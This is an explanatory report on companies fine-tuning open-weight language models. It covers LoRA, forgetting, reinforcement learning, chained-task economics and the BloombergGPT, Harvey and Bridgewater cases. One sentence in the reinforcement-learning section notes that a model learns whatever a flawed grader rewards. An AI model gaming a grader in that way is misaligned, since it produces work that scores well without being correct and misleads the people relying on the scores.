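# Fine-tuning open-weight AI models inside companies: who benefits, and what it means for software and data vendors

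## Open weights, fine-tuning and uneven capability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Developers of open-weight models usually don't release the training data. Customers can also use a model through an API, where the seller keeps the weights on its own servers and charges for remote access per token, a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word. Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, mostly reach customers through APIs, and the best open-weight models trail them by some months.

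Fine-tuning means further training an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples for particular tasks. Companies have long been able to do this, but cost and difficulty deterred most of them until better open-weight models and cheaper training tools arrived. The research firm Forrester lists recently released models from Thomson Reuters and Harvey for legal work, Travelers for insurance underwriting, Optimizely for marketing and Tech Mahindra for Hindi. A fine-tuned model is usually strong at a few tasks and ordinary or worse at the rest. Who profits, and for how long, depends on how the company adapted the model and how its tasks fit together.

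### What a company can do with the weights

The seller of a model offered through an API controls nearly everything except the text the customer puts in, including the price and the date a version is withdrawn. A company that holds the weights can train the model on its own records without sending them to a model seller, keep a version for as long as it likes, and run it on its own hardware. Forrester suggests this for staff at remote sites with poor connections, for firms that must keep control of their data, and as a fallback when an outside service fails. Whether it also saves money depends mostly on volume.

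Some arrangements fall in between. Reddit, for example, built its moderation model with Amazon's Nova Forge, a service that supplies partly trained models and managed training infrastructure.

"Open" also covers a wide range of permissions. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (September 2026), the analyst firm RedMonk classed 51% of the 96 models it tracked as open in some fashion. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache, a standard open-source software licence, but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Size is a barrier too, as few companies could run a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on their own machines.

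### Adapting a model without training it

Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. The company writes instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and the weights stay the same, so prompting cannot damage the model. But the company pays for the tokens in those instructions on every request.

A retrieval system looks up documents when the model is used and puts the relevant passages into the prompt, again without changing the weights. It needs a well-kept collection of documents and a search tool that finds the right ones. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes retrieval as the default for companies whose questions concern documents that the model's vendor never trained on. The search becomes the weak point, because the model will quote the wrong passage if the search returns it.

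*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024 that the models had not seen in training. Mistral-7B scored 28% unaided, barely above chance, and 65% with retrieval. Further training on the raw articles raised its score only to 32%, while supervised training on questions with answers raised it to 81%. The 81% score overstates the benefit of fine-tuning because the researchers generated the training and test questions from the same passages, so the model had already seen many of the tested facts in question form. A company whose facts change weekly would need another training run for every change, whereas retrieval needs only a new document.

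Some knowledge is hard to supply through retrieval, however. C3 AI, a business software company, has a proprietary programming system that does not appear in public training data. Models using retrieval alone passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests, according to Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026). With agents and tools, frontier models passed around 60%, but took roughly two minutes per response.

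### Changing the weights

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the lightest common way to train a model on private examples. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices, and LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling constant, B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows (a "rank" of 16), the two together hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original. The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021), reported cutting the trainable parameters of GPT-3 by as much as 10,000 times.

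Thousands or tens of thousands of examples are often enough. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, compared LoRA add-ons of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. It found equal results on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the add-on covered the right layers and was trained at a suitable learning rate. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded what the add-on could store. Hugging Face's practical guide to that result, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, puts the computation needed at about 67% of that for full fine-tuning. LoRA also has an operating advantage, because one server can hold a single copy of the base model and many add-ons, such as one for contracts and another for customer support.

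Full supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of data, inputs paired with good answers, but updates every weight. It can make use of larger datasets, but it usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model, and it can weaken any skill the model already had.

Researchers call that damage forgetting, meaning that new training overwrites what the model could do before. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (March 2026) trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on several tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on the earlier tasks by 19.9 points, and LoRA by only 0.6. The fully fine-tuned model still finished with the higher average, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA had also learned less.

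Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, disputed that LoRA has any inherent advantage. They tried many learning rates (the size of each training step) on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, and for every model trained with LoRA they found a fully fine-tuned one that forgot less and learned at least as much, as long as they used the same training algorithm as in pretraining. However, both models are small and old, and LoRA still tends to forget less when a company simply picks the learning rate that scores best on its own task, which is probably more common.

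Models fine-tuned with LoRA can still lose general ability, though. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) compares LoRA with five other small add-ons, using two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters trained on 20,000 mathematics or coding examples. The study measured the loss of general ability by how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary encyclopedia text. Task scores were often close, but this loss differed more, and LoRA limited it most consistently. A good score on the target task is therefore a poor guide to how much general ability a model has lost. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters's early LoRA models improved on the tasks the company had chosen while their other abilities deteriorated. The company later relied on tests that could detect when a model improved at law but got worse at everything else.

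In continued pretraining, the company trains the model on raw domain text, with no questions or answers attached, to add knowledge before any task training. This uses far more data than task training. Cisco used billions of tokens of security text, and Thomson Reuters used a mixture of 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other material. Yang and colleagues got a poor result with raw text, but their experiment is weak evidence about training at this scale because they trained only a rank-16 add-on, and only in the attention layers, which relate words to one another. Thinking Machines Lab found that add-ons confined to those layers do markedly worse.

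To measure what models forget in further training, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it. Average scores can hide these losses, because a model that scores 80% before and after may have lost ten answers in a hundred and gained ten others. Across almost 30 combinations of model and training, they found low to moderate forgetting from continued pretraining, and somewhat less in larger models. Some of the loss was in following instructions. For example, a model specialised for coding might answer a question about a US president and then append code. Including a few examples in the prompt partly fixed this.

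The usual defence against forgetting is replay, which mixes general text back into the domain data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) traces work on the problem back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It also reports that replay can improve the target task itself, and in one 2026 study replay made the domain data up to 2.06 times as effective.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the model towards answers that scored well. The company needs realistic tasks and a reliable way to score attempts, but it doesn't have to write example answers. Each score carries very little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 LoRA add-on to an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. Consistent with this, LoRA matched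 full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may also do less damage to old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared it with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. They attribute this to the model learning from its own attempts, which keeps it close to its previous behaviour, whereas supervised examples can move it arbitrarily far away. Harmon and colleagues found similar forgetting with both methods, but they compared finished models with different training recipes, so the matched comparison is better evidence about the method itself. A bad grader is a risk specific to reinforcement learning, because the model learns whatever the grader rewards.

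Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Developers often use it to get examples for the methods above, by sending millions of questions to a stronger model and training on its answers. RedMonk notes that Google distilled Gemma from Gemini and Anthropic distilled Haiku from Opus. Distillation saves a company from paying experts to write answers, but the new model can pick up the stronger model's mistakes along with its skills. It also carries a legal risk, because many sellers' terms restrict the use of their models to train others, and how copyright law applies is unsettled.

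### Separable tasks and chained steps

All of these methods leave a model with an uneven capability profile, a pattern of strong and weak results across tasks. General models have one too. In RedMonk's comparison, Kimi K3 ranked third on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and tenth on the Vals Index, which covers more practical work by AI agents. Fine-tuning tends to make the profile more uneven, because it improves some results and can worsen others.

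Suppose a model succeeds 98% of the time on nine kinds of task and 50% of the time on a tenth. If the tasks are equally common and separable, meaning that each is useful by itself, the model gets about 93% of the work right. The company can do better by sending the tenth kind of task to a different model or to a person. It then avoids almost all the harm from the weakness and keeps the narrow model's gain on each task it does well. Thomson Reuters uses its own model this way for 5 to 10% of the processing in CoCounsel, its legal assistant, mainly to read large sets of contracts. Commercial models do most of the rest.

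Now suppose that the same ten items are consecutive steps in one job, and that an error in any of them spoils the result. If errors are independent, the chance of a good result is the product of the ten success rates:

0.98⁹ × 0.50 ≈ 0.42.

Raising the weak step's success rate from 50% to 90% would raise the whole chain's from 42% to about 75% (0.98⁹ × 0.90). Making the other nine steps perfect instead would raise it only to 50%. Errors in real work may well be correlated, which would change the 42%, but correlation cannot raise the chain's success rate above that of its weakest step.

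The economics of this predates language models. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. He defined a worker's quality, q, as the expected share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining everything, or a certain loss of 5% of the value. Leaving out capital, expected output with n tasks is then

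y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where B is output per worker when every task goes perfectly. Quantity cannot replace quality in this formula: two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

Quality in one task is also worth more when quality in the others is high. In the ten-step example, improving the weak step from 50% to 90% adds 33 points to the overall success rate if the other nine steps succeed 98% of the time, but only about 5 points if they succeed 80% of the time. So as general models improve on the ordinary steps, fixing the difficult one becomes more valuable, until a general model can do that step as well.

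*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, this improvement is worth more than before, so income from labour can rise under partial automation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and has more time for strategy. He adds that there might simply be less legal work, and fewer lawyers doing it.

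When the steps of a job depend on one another, the gain goes to whoever can repair or cover the weak step, provided few others can. That could be a company with years of records showing how its experts handle the step, a vendor whose data supplies the missing facts, or an employee who catches the errors. In Kremer's model, competition drives firms' profits to zero, and the rewards go to skill and capital. Similarly, a repair that every rival can copy would mostly lead to lower prices for customers.

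### Redesigning the chain

Companies can also work around the weak step. If a quick test shows that the step has failed, the model can try again. Three independent attempts at 50% produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, which raises the whole chain's success rate to about 73%, nearly as high as the repair does. But a model that fails because it lacks a fact will probably fail all three times. Giving the step to a person who gets it right 98% of the time raises the chain's success rate to about 82%.

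*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. In its example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI does the middle three steps and a person checks only the draft report. One check covers the whole block, so adding a neighbouring step requires no extra checking but lowers the chance that the block succeeds. It can therefore be better to leave a step with AI even when a person would do that step better on its own. In data on business processes and occupations, Demirer, Horton and colleagues found that AI-executed steps cluster together, and that AI does a smaller share of the work where the suitable steps are scattered. These findings are correlations. They also used a language model to order the occupations' tasks, but processes documented by practitioners showed the same patterns.

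Firms can also change which tasks belong to each job, so the weak step one person covers today may later move to someone else. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models firms that split or widen jobs as machines take over parts of them, with each job's wage set by its most expert task.

The objection limits the gain from repairing a weak step but doesn't eliminate it. A company won't pay more for a better model at that step than a workaround would cost, and that cost depends heavily on where the step falls in the chain. A workaround is cheap at the end, where someone reads the output anyway, but handing a middle step to a person splits the chain in two, and the company has to pay for a second check.

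## BloombergGPT: a finance model that general models overtook

BloombergGPT, which the financial news and data company Bloomberg presented in March 2023, is the usual example of a specialised model that general models overtook. Every model in the case is now several generations old, and a company that wants its own model can start from an open one instead of training one from scratch. People still draw the lesson that progress in general models erases the advantages of specialised ones, but how far that holds depends on how Bloomberg built the model and which models it competed with.

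### How Bloomberg built it

Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, reasoned that a general model could handle the variety of Bloomberg's language tasks, but that most of those tasks concerned finance, where a specialised model would do better. They therefore trained one model on roughly equal amounts of general and financial text.

| Part of the corpus | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
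| Finance: web pages | 298 | 42.0% |
| Finance: news, other than articles by Bloomberg's journalists | 38 | 5.3% |
| Finance: company filings | 14 | 2.0% |
| Finance: press releases | 9 | 1.2% |
| Finance: Bloomberg's own articles and analysis | 5 | 0.7% |
| General: The Pile (books, code, research papers, web pages) | 184 | 25.9% |
| General: C4 (a cleaned web crawl) | 138 | 19.5% |
| General: Wikipedia | 24 | 3.4% |
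| Total | 709 | 100% |

The financial half of the training data covered March 2007 to July 2022. About four fifths of it came from web pages on sites Bloomberg had chosen as relevant to finance. Bloomberg's own journalism made up less than 1% of all the training data, so a determined competitor could probably have collected much of the rest.

Even so, Bloomberg ran short of text. The team had a budget of 1.3 million GPU hours, and a standard rule for balancing model size against training data called for about 1.1 trillion tokens. They chose not to add more general text because they didn't want finance to fall below half of the training data. They settled on 50.6 billion parameters, the largest model they could train on all their data while keeping about 30% of the budget for failures and restarts.

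The final run used 512 Nvidia A100 GPUs on Amazon's cloud for about 53 days. It covered 569 billion tokens, about 80% of the corpus, and the team ended it when the model stopped improving at predicting text it hadn't seen. That comes to about 650,000 GPU hours, which *FinGPT* (2023), a paper on open financial models, priced at $2.67 million. The figure leaves out abandoned attempts, salaries and the cost of assembling the archive.

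### The tests of March 2023

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT on financial tasks with three open models of the time, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). The prompts contained a few worked examples but no description of the task, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Most scores were F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both false alarms and misses.

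On five public financial tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5, against 52 to 54 for the other models, and came first in four. On Bloomberg's private sentiment tests, where the model judges whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country, it also averaged 62.5, against 29 to 36 for the others. The widest gap was on company news, where it scored 80 and the others scored between 14 and 21.

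That last gap overstates what the finance text taught the model. Guessing at random among three labels (positive, negative, neutral) would score about 33 or more, so the other models probably failed to work out Bloomberg's labelling rules from five examples. The team also acknowledged that BloombergGPT had probably seen many of the test texts, without their labels, during training.

Results on other tests were more mixed. BLOOM was better at finding the names of people, companies and places in Bloomberg's documents (64.8 against 62.6). BloombergGPT was better at naming the stock ticker of each company mentioned, scoring 64.8 against 58.8 for OPT and 45.4 for BLOOM. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, it matched BLOOM at about 39%, though it was less than a third of the size, so training on finance text had not reduced its general ability. OpenAI's older GPT-3 scored 44%, a figure the team took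 from published results.

Examples in the paper show how quickly such knowledge goes out of date. Asked for the head of Citigroup, GPT-NeoX named Michael Corbat, who had left in 2021, while BloombergGPT correctly named Jane Fraser. But BloombergGPT also named Greg Becker as head of Silicon Valley Bank, which regulators closed in the month the paper appeared. Using the model to write database queries holds up better, because the queries fetch current figures. Given three examples, it could turn a plain request such as "apple and ibm market cap and eps" into Bloomberg's query language.

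### GPT-4 on the same kinds of task

None of these comparisons included ChatGPT or GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month the BloombergGPT paper came out. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan, tested both models on eight financial datasets, five of which Bloomberg had used. They also compared them with small models trained for each task. The table gives GPT-4's best result on each dataset. Scores are F1, except in the two question-answering rows, which show the percentage of correct answers.

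| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sentiment of tweets about a stock | – | 72 | 72 |
| Tagging headlines about gold prices | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Classifying relations between names in company filings | – | 47 | 56 |
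| Calculations from earnings reports | – | 78 | 69 |
| The same in a conversation | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five shared tests. Its widest lead over the small models was on questions that required calculation. On the single questions of this type, writing out the reasoning raised GPT-4's score from 69% to 78% and ChatGPT's from 49% to 64%. Human experts scored 91%. ChatGPT still made basic errors, once adding three correct figures and getting a total $1 billion too high.

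GPT-4 only matched the small models on sentiment. LSEG, a financial data company that competes with Bloomberg, had a similar result, with GPT-4 slightly ahead of FinBERT, a small financial model, on sentiment and theme classification. LSEG benefited because it got this result by writing better prompts, without paying for a model of its own.

The small models kept a clear lead in tagging headlines, finding names and classifying relations. In all three tasks, answers must fit a fixed scheme that people have already applied to many examples. Li and colleagues suggested that the post-training behind ChatGPT helps with answering questions but was not designed for such labelling. But the small models' strength was narrow. An old statistical method scored 83 at finding names when trained on similar financial agreements, and 17 when trained on general text.

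The comparison with BloombergGPT is rougher than it looks in the table. Bloomberg never released the model, so Li and colleagues had to copy its scores from Bloomberg's paper. Their news-headline data had six kinds of tag, while Bloomberg's had nine. BloombergGPT's one win, on finding names, rests on 98 test samples, and GPT-NeoX, a general model less than half its size, had scored the same. The conversation test probably understates GPT-4's lead, because GPT-4 had to build on its own earlier answers, including mistakes, while Bloomberg's team appears to have supplied the correct ones.

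The study also left out Bloomberg's private tests, where BloombergGPT's margin had been largest. GPT-4 might also have applied the company's labelling rules poorly, or a page of instructions might have been enough for it to apply them well.

### The argument that general progress erases narrow advantages

In the best-known statement of this lesson, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that the strongest general models beat specialised ones even in specialised topics, and that companies' proprietary data may be less useful to them than they think. Investors applied the argument to other industries. *Harvey* (Maxwell, 2025), a profile of the legal software company, cited the BloombergGPT comparison as a reason to expect general models to win in law.

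General models can overtake specialised ones because their developers spread the cost of improving them over a huge number of customers, and each new version gets better at many tasks at once. A specialised model improves only when its owner pays for more training. Any initial lead therefore shrinks, and rivals can use the general model by paying only for tokens.

A simple sum helps to show what the argument assumes. Write the specialised model's lead at time t as

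lead(t) = b + Δ − g(t),

where b is the score of the general model it started from, Δ is what specialisation added, and g(t) is the score of the best general model at that time. BloombergGPT had no starting model, but OPT was the nearest to it in size and can stand in for one. On the conversation test OPT scored 28 and BloombergGPT 43, so the finance text was worth about 15 points. GPT-4 scored 76. Bloomberg would have needed more than three times the gain just to draw level. On this test a low b did far more damage than a small Δ.

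Several features of the project kept b low, including the model's size. Li and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT and GPT-4 won partly because they were larger. But size can't be the whole explanation, because BLOOM had three and a half times as many parameters as BloombergGPT and did worse on most of the finance tests. Training from scratch also kept b low, because nearly half of the tokens went toward general language ability that other developers' models already had. But Bloomberg's alternatives were poor. Meta's LLaMA, a stronger open model of similar size, came out while the team was writing its paper, and the team had not yet received the weights.

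BloombergGPT had also been trained only to predict the next token, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback as well. This difference may explain why GPT-4 had a large lead over BloombergGPT on answering questions but none on finding names. It can't be confirmed as the cause from these results, because the models differed in size and training data too.

Finally, the published model was not updated. Its financial text ended in July 2022, while Li and colleagues used the July 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. *FinGPT* raised the same problem in 2023, arguing that financial knowledge goes out of date quickly and frequent retraining costs too much.

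So the case is good evidence against training a mid-sized model from scratch on raw domain text and then leaving it unchanged. It is much weaker evidence about a company that starts from a strong open model and trains it on the task, which raises both b and Δ. The small models in the table are a better guide to that approach, and in 2023 they still led on three of the eight tasks.

### A second case, in law

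Harvey, the subject of Maxwell's profile, sells AI software to law firms. It worked with OpenAI on a model custom-trained on case law for tasks such as drafting documents and answering questions about complex litigation. Harvey (2025) announced in May that seven models, three of them from companies other than OpenAI, outperformed the system it had first tested on its own benchmark less than a year earlier. It explained that general models had improved at basic legal reasoning, which left less reason to tune a model for it.

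The fate of the case-law model is less certain. Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, a note for investors, reports that Harvey scrapped its fine-tuned model, but Harvey's announcement described a whole system falling behind and did not name the case-law model. By November 2025, Harvey's help page listed only general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so Harvey had probably stopped using the custom model by then.

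Harvey kept its customers after its own model lost its lead. It ran the newer models inside its software and sent each task to the model that suited it. Those models were still better at some tasks than others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was strong at drafting but weak at preparing for trial, because it struggled with rules of evidence such as hearsay.

### Which conditions had changed by 2026

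In August 2026 Harvey went back to a model of its own, called Tenet, built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model more than fifty times the size of BloombergGPT. Harvey skipped pretraining and used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments, each with documents, a request from a partner and a marking scheme written by experts. It trained only a LoRA add-on, using about 150 Nvidia B300 chips over two months. That is roughly a third of BloombergGPT's GPU hours, though on much faster chips.

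On Harvey's own benchmark of long legal assignments, Tenet fully completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points, and placed second among the models compared. This implies that it still didn't fully complete about four assignments in five. Tenet also improved on two outside benchmarks, but on one of them part of the gain came from Harvey's software, which alone had raised the untrained Kimi K3 from 58.8% to 67.5%. On the hard part of a test of professional reasoning, Tenet scored 36.8% and Kimi K3 scored 36.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful.

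A specialised model still doesn't improve between training runs. Tenet will therefore age as BloombergGPT did, and results from its first month can't show how long its position will last. Updating Tenet should be easier than updating BloombergGPT was, because Harvey can reuse its assignments and marking schemes on the next open model, though it would have to run the training again.

Cost has also become a reason to specialise. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* points out that Harvey paid a potential rival for every request it sent to an outside model. For extracting facts from thousands of documents, Harvey trained a different open model, GLM-5.2, and reported slightly better answers and clearly better citations than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. A general model would have to match the price as well as the quality to erase that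 kind of advantage.

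## Bridgewater: training a model on its investors' judgments

Investors at Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, could recognise a useful document at a glance but struggled to explain how. That made training a model harder than at Harvey, where experts could write marking schemes for the work they wanted a model to do. In June 2026 Bridgewater's research group, AIA Labs, reported that an open-weight model trained on its investors' judgments sorted financial documents more accurately than any frontier model it had tried, and much more cheaply. Su, Zhu and colleagues at AIA Labs describe the experiment in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*.

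Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service on which Bridgewater trained the model. The customer writes the training program and Tinker runs the GPUs. According to Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the program needs only four functions, which generate text, compute how the weights should change, update the weights and save the training state. Tinker started in October 2025 with 14 open models and has since added more than 20. Customers own whatever they upload, and Thinking Machines promises not to train on it, which matters to a fund that treats its judgment as a trade secret.

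### The six tasks

Bridgewater chose six small jobs from its investors' daily reading.

| Material | What the model has to decide |
|---|---|
| Financial articles | Whether the article is relevant to a senior investment professional |
| Central bank documents | Whether the document signals the direction of future interest rate changes |
| Research documents | Whether the document helps to answer an investor's question |
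| Recurring research reports | Whether the report contains new analysis or only repeated boilerplate, and on which page the new analysis ends |
| Other documents | Where the boilerplate begins |
| Emails | Where the boilerplate begins |

Accuracy here means the share of documents on which the model gave the same answer as Bridgewater's investors. The researchers also computed F1 for the three yes-or-no tasks at the top of the table.

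The investors judged a *Financial Times* article on Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant, and one on US shares falling after Trump threatened new tariffs on China relevant. Both articles mix geopolitics and finance, so a rule based on subject matter would not tell them apart. The tasks are independent, since a mistake on one email does no harm to the next.

### Where prompting stopped

Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated each task. Bridgewater's experts then wrote fuller instructions and changed some of the questions. For example, an article about a small company's stock market listing is financial but of little interest to an investor who follows whole economies, so the researchers asked the models to label articles as relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, or irrelevant.

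These changes raised average accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. Investors wanted at least 80% before they would rely on a system.

Bridgewater's explanation is that a prompt can include only what an expert can put into words, and much of an investor's judgment is tacit: investors use it but can't state it. A better general model doesn't solve this, because the missing information is in neither its training data nor its instructions. Consistent with that, GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2, though it cost 43% more.

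But the tacit part looks smaller than this explanation suggests. Written instructions recovered about 28 of the 50 points that the plain prompts missed. Training recovered only 6.5 more, but that was enough to take the model past the investors' threshold.

### Finding the wrong labels

Bridgewater first bought labels from outside vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on them did poorly. When the researchers read the reasoning that the models wrote before answering, they found that the labels themselves were often wrong. Having investors check every document would have been expensive, so the researchers looked for a way to send them only the doubtful ones:

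1. They trained a model on the vendors' labels.
2. They ran that model on the same documents and compared its answers with the labels it had learned from.
3. Where the two differed, they sent the document to Bridgewater's experts for a fresh judgment.
4. They trained on the corrected set and measured accuracy on documents they had held back.

The method relies on a model learning consistent patterns more easily than exceptions. If the vendors marked 50 similar articles as irrelevant and one as relevant by mistake, the model will tend to call all 51 irrelevant and so disagree with the mistaken label. Some disagreements come from difficult documents instead, and those are also worth an expert's review. If the model disagreed with 1,500 of 10,000 labels, the experts would read those 1,500 documents.

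The method can't find mistakes that the labellers make consistently. If they always wrongly marked small stock market listings as relevant, for example, the model would learn that rule and agree with the labels, so no expert would see the documents. People without an investor's training seem likely to make this sort of error, and Bridgewater did not publish an estimate of how many errors remained.

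In its own version of the article, Bridgewater credits the improvement to its investors' labels rather than to the kind of public financial text that BloombergGPT mostly learned finance from.

### The training recipe

The researchers started from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, because academics had already studied how well it responds to fine-tuning. They trained it with reinforcement learning, beginning with a standard method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts each question several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. This removes the need for a second model to predict how well each attempt should have done.

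GRPO alone raised accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%, but the model was still less accurate than the best frontier model with a good prompt. A company that tried only this standard recipe might well have given up on fine-tuning. Bridgewater made three changes, then measured each one's effect by removing it from the finished recipe.

| Version of Qwen3-235B | Average accuracy, six tasks | Average F1, three tasks |
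|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8% | 55.2 |
| GRPO alone | 73.5% | 89.0 |
| Full recipe | 84.7% | 93.0 |
| Without interleaved batches | 72.2% | 89.0 |
| Without the clipped CISPO loss | 74.6% | 90.6 |
| Without on-policy distillation | 72.4% | 87.9 |
| With distillation, but a teacher that never changes | 81.6% | 89.4 |

Interleaving concerns the order of the training examples, which the model processes in batches. The researchers could finish one task before starting the next, mix all six tasks in every batch, or give each batch a single task and rotate through them. Rotation worked best. Training on the tasks one after another can make the model worse at the early ones, but Bridgewater does not explain why mixed batches did worse than rotation.

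CISPO changes how much each token counts. The model produces its attempts with one version of its weights, and training then updates those weights, so the attempts soon come from a slightly outdated model. The usual correction multiplies each token's influence by

w = (probability under the current model) / (probability under the model that wrote it).

A token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 gets a weight of 4, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Some methods ignore tokens whose probability has moved too far. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which introduced CISPO, caps the weight instead. With a cap of 2, that token would get a weight of 2, and every token would still contribute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as accepting some bias in return for steadier training. Bridgewater used an asymmetric version, with different limits on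 large and small weights.

On-policy distillation has a teacher model assess the answers that the student model itself writes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares it to a chess coach who grades every move, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tells the player only who won. Bridgewater's version is looser. It gives each answer one adjusted score,

r = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher),

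where the average runs over the tokens of the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the student writes words that the teacher would have thought unlikely, the score falls. Training then compares each r with the average r, as GRPO does with plain rewards.

The teacher was initially the untrained Qwen model. Every 20 steps, the researchers replaced it with the current student, but only if the student had set a new record on a separate validation set. The penalty therefore kept the student close to the best version so far, even after a bad stretch of training. Updating the teacher this way improved the score by 3.1 points over keeping the original teacher throughout.

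*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found that distillation succeeds when the teacher and student have compatible reasoning patterns and the teacher has abilities the student lacks. An earlier copy of the student easily meets the first condition but has few such abilities, so Bridgewater's teacher probably served mainly to limit drift. Because the teacher came from the same open model as the student, Bridgewater also avoided the restrictions that sellers place on training with their models' outputs.

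Removing any one of the three changes lowers accuracy by 10 to 12 points, to roughly the level of GRPO alone, although all three together add only 11 points to GRPO. Either each change works only with the other two, or results vary a lot between runs. Bridgewater published only one figure for each version, so either explanation is possible.

### How far to trust the comparison

The trained model scored 84.7%, 6.5 points above the best frontier model's 78.2%. That is 153 mistakes in 1,000 documents against 218, or 29.8% fewer. The trained model also cost 13.8 times less per task to run. It scored 44.8% before specialisation, so Bridgewater's labels added 39.9 points. In the BloombergGPT case, Bloomberg's finance text was worth about 15 points on the test used there. Bridgewater also started with a model that somebody else had paid to pretrain.

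Bridgewater did not publish the cost of the labels or the training, so outsiders cannot calculate when the model's lower running cost would recoup that spending. If the project had cost $100,000 and a frontier model cost two cents per document, Bridgewater would have had to process about 5.4 million documents to break even. At lower volumes, the model's accuracy would have to justify the expense.

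The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison isn't independent, since Thinking Machines and Bridgewater both have an interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells the training service, and Bridgewater sells its skill as an investor. Bridgewater's incentives were mixed, though. Fortune (2024) reported that Greg Jensen, one of its investment chiefs, had invested in OpenAI's first funding round and was an early backer of Anthropic.

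The choice of tasks is harder to assess because Bridgewater published only what it had cleared for release. It said that many internal tasks follow the same pattern, but it would naturally keep its most valuable tasks private, and the advantage on those could be larger or smaller.

The comparison also gave the models different information, since Qwen learned from a large set of corrected labels while the frontier models received instructions. Bridgewater doesn't report giving the frontier models similar labelled documents through retrieval, the natural alternative to training. It also doesn't report how often two investors agree. If they disagree on one document in ten, 84.7% is already close to the highest score a model could be expected to reach.

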